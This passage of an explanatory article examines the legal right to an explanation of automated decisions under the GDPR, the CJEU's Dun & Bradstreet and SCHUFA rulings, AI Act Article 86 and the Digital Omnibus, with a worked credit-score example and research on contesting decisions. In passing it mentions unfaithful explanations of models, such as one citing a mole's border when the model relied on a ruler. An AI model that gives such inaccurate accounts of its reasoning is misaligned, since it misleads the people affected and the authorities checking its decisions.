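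The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the assessment behind the refusal, and why that assessment differed from the equally weighted score it sent CK. The epilepsy researchers sometimes left out a finding that had influenced their model and substituted one that medical experts considered relevant. A company that did the same in a refusal letter would probably break the law.

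The CJEU also suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be clear enough, meaning one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court left that decision to the Vienna court, and the company still has to make clear which data it used.

A different part of Article 15 gives people a copy of their data, so they can check whether it is correct. Checking the explanation is harder. CK had reason to doubt the explanation because a very good score contradicted the refusal, but someone who receives a false explanation that fits the decision has no reason to doubt it.

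### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the case and decides how much the person may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with no information.

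An authority that receives the formula and the data could also recalculate the score and compare it with the company's explanation. The judgment doesn't expressly require this, only that the authority decide how much to disclose. The recalculation might help someone in CK's position more than the formula, which few customers could use.

### When a shared decision counts as automated

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. But credit agencies usually just send a score to a bank or phone company, where an employee may make the final decision.

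The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that the harm to an applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used its score, according to the National Law Review. The CJEU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. In the SCHUFA case, a score that was too low almost always led to refusal, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

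Without this ruling, an applicant could be left with no explanation from either company, because the agency would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how the agency calculated the score.

The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another checks the payslips of 100 such applicants and accepts 40. The first lender clearly draws strongly on the score. The second probably doesn't, so the applicants it rejects may have no right to an explanation under Article 15, even though the score counted against them.

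The legal test therefore depends on whether employees relied on the score, not whether they trusted it. As in the experiments, agreement alone doesn't prove reliance, because a careful employee judging each case independently might still agree with an accurate score in 98 cases out of 100. A court could look at whether employees had other evidence, time to read it and permission to overrule the score.

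### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a second right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers more shared decisions because it is enough that an organisation based its decision on an AI system's output. The system's use must be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and some policing, but the right excludes the listed uses in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

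The organisation using the system must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A patient whose dermatologist used AI usually does not have this right, because diagnostic software is mostly high-risk under the Act's rules for regulated products, in Annex I.

Credit applicants may have a third right, under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026.

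| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores that a third party draws on strongly | Those based on the output of an Annex III system | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
| What the person learns | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
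| Who explains | The company responsible for processing the data | The organisation that used the system | The lender |

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already does. AlgoSoc also expects the GDPR to limit Article 86's practical importance. A simple phone contract like CK's is probably not a credit agreement, so the GDPR would remain her best route to an explanation. Article 86 could matter most for decisions such as hiring, where the GDPR's rule may not apply if a manager seriously considers other evidence.

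In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention challenges, but the CJEU could still read that purpose into it, since the court relied heavily on that purpose when it interpreted the GDPR.

### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone this right?

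The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus did not change the article's wording. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026. On its face, then, the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies.

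A company could object that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 would therefore have nothing to apply to until then. The obvious reply is that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The Omnibus also gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay, and an employer doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it rejected an applicant.

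The second objection is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, including organisations that use them, only if the design later changes significantly. A literal reading could exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps an old system unchanged, while public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply. But the Omnibus describes the exemption as a grace period that spares existing products additional requirements and certification, which suggests that its drafters had in mind the building and selling of systems rather than people's requests for reasons.

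Until a court settles this, anyone refused by an automated system should cite the GDPR as well as Article 86. The GDPR may change too. Amendments to it were still being negotiated when the Omnibus took effect, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

### One refusal explained in three ways

To see what the Court's standard means in practice, imagine a credit agency that gives every applicant 60 points. It subtracts 12 for each bill left unpaid in the past year, unless the customer disputed the bill, and 6 if she moved house in that year. It adds 10 for three years of paid phone bills. A phone company accepts everyone with at least 50 points and refuses everyone else. An applicant with two unpaid bills, a recent move and three years of paid phone bills gets

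60 − (2 × 12) − 6 + 10 = 40

and the company refuses her. The agency could explain this in any of three ways.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Your score was 40, and you needed 50. Two unpaid bills cost you 24 points and your recent move cost you 6. Three years of paid phone bills earned you 10. |
| Counterfactual | If you had left one bill unpaid instead of two, your score would have been 52 and the company would have accepted you. |
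| Argument-based | You left two bills unpaid last year and recently moved, which both count against you. You have paid your phone bills for three years, but this does not outweigh two unpaid bills. We ignore bills that a customer has disputed, but we have no record that you disputed either of these. |

All three are short and readable, so they pass the part of the test that a bare formula fails.

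The attribution covers all the data, and it is faithful because this score is a sum. If the agency used a neural network and LIME, the points would only be approximations. A reader who is good at arithmetic can work out from the attribution that one fewer unpaid bill would have been enough, but not that disputed bills don't count.

The counterfactual has the form the CJEU mentioned, and it shows most directly what would have changed the result. But it covers only the unpaid bills, so if the agency has mixed up her address with someone else's, she won't find out that her supposed move counted against her. The Court wants people to understand which of their data a company used, so the counterfactual would probably be insufficient without a list of the other data.

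The argument-based version comes closest to describing procedure and principles. It includes an exception, so an applicant who disputed one of the bills knows what to send the agency. But she can't tell from it that removing one bill would be enough. This version also meets the standard only if the agency actually applies the exception.

The best answer would be the argument-based text followed by the counterfactual, which together are only about 80 words long. The applicant needs to know about the exception, but it doesn't have to appear as an argument, since the agency could have chosen the counterfactual "if you had disputed one bill". This model has only four rules, and real credit models can be much harder to explain.

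### Can people tell whether the decision was wrong?

Suppose one of the two unpaid bills belongs to another person with the same name. None of the three explanations reveals this, so the applicant has to recognise the mistake herself and prove it.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that common technical explanations cannot show that a decision was wrong. It distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, in which a person accepts that the decision was correct and asks what she could change to get a better one. For example, she might pay off a debt as recourse, or contest the decision by proving that the debt was never hers.

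Their argument compares three decisions about the same applicant:

- The decision that would have been right is to accept her if she would in fact have paid.
- The decision that her true data support is to accept her if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to accept her if p̂(x̃) > τ.

Here x stands for her true data and x̃ for the data on file. The true probability that someone with given data will pay is p, the model's estimate of it is p̂, and the lowest probability the company will accept is τ. The actual decision can be wrong because the data on file are wrong, the model's estimate is wrong, or the data leave out something important about her.

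A counterfactual describes only how the estimate p̂ changes near x̃. Suppose it shows that the company would have accepted someone who earned €5 more a month. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the company has misjudged one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. LIME has a similar limit. It might show that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If LIME approximates the model well enough, this proves that the model is inaccurate for some similar applicants, but not that it is wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a comparable result for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a company has little reason to reverse a decision on such evidence.

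The paper proposes that three kinds of evidence should count for more. The first is proof that the data are wrong, together with a chance to rerun the model on the correct data. For the applicant with the namesake, the corrected score would be 52, and the company's own rule would require it to accept her.

The second is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. If the company's model is a random draw from these, then

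probability that its decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share of models that accept, share that refuse)

Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. If her data justify acceptance, 70% of the models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 30% are. Either way, the chance of an error is at least 30%. This is a good reason for a person to review the case, although the 70 models may be right. Even if all 100 models agreed, they might have learned the same error. The calculation also assumes that the data are correct, so it would not help the applicant whose data include someone else's bill.

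The third kind is evidence the model did not use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might have drafts that show how she wrote it, but no explanation of the software's output would mention them.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. The CJEU's judgment supports this for evidence of wrong data, since people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. The judgment doesn't mention comparing a decision with those of other models.

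The criticism is correct about proof, but the CJEU asked only for an explanation that lets people understand a decision well enough to contest it. In the example, the counterfactual shows that the second bill decided the result, though not that the bill belongs to someone else. An applicant who knows this will look for that bill first, and the company can't dismiss the mistake as irrelevant.

Some researchers want to improve counterfactuals rather than replace them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals. Practical advice should cover things a person can change, but evidence of discrimination often concerns things she can't, such as race or gender. Software that offers only practical advice could therefore leave out the counterfactual a court would want to see. The paper recommends examining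 several counterfactuals, not only the smallest change that would have altered the result.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes adding information about the circumstances in which an explanation holds. For the invented refusal, a card might add that one fewer unpaid bill would have been enough as long as her phone payments earned at least eight points. This would protect people from relying on advice that fails after a small change in their circumstances. It would do less for someone who believes the company has the wrong facts.

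Górski makes a more fundamental objection, calling the use of technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" in which companies formally comply with the law but customers learn nothing they can use. In earlier studies, lawyers who saw the output of LIME and similar methods were unsure what to make of it. Górski wants companies to also give a justification, a chain of argument connecting the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms. He points out that nobody expects a judge to describe the activity of her neurons, but she can't simply write that an expert has decided the case.

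A justification would help the applicant question whether a recent move is a fair reason to refuse a phone contract, which a list of points cannot settle. But a sensible justification can still hide the real reason for a decision, like the text that cited the mole's border when the model had based its output on a ruler. The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" guards against this if an authority checks the explanation.

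Someone at the company must also consider the applicant's reply. The GDPR entitles her to human intervention when the company relies on contractual necessity or her consent. If she sends proof that the bill isn't hers, an employee has to be able to correct the file and change the decision. An employee who only reruns the model on the old data will get 40 points and refuse her again.
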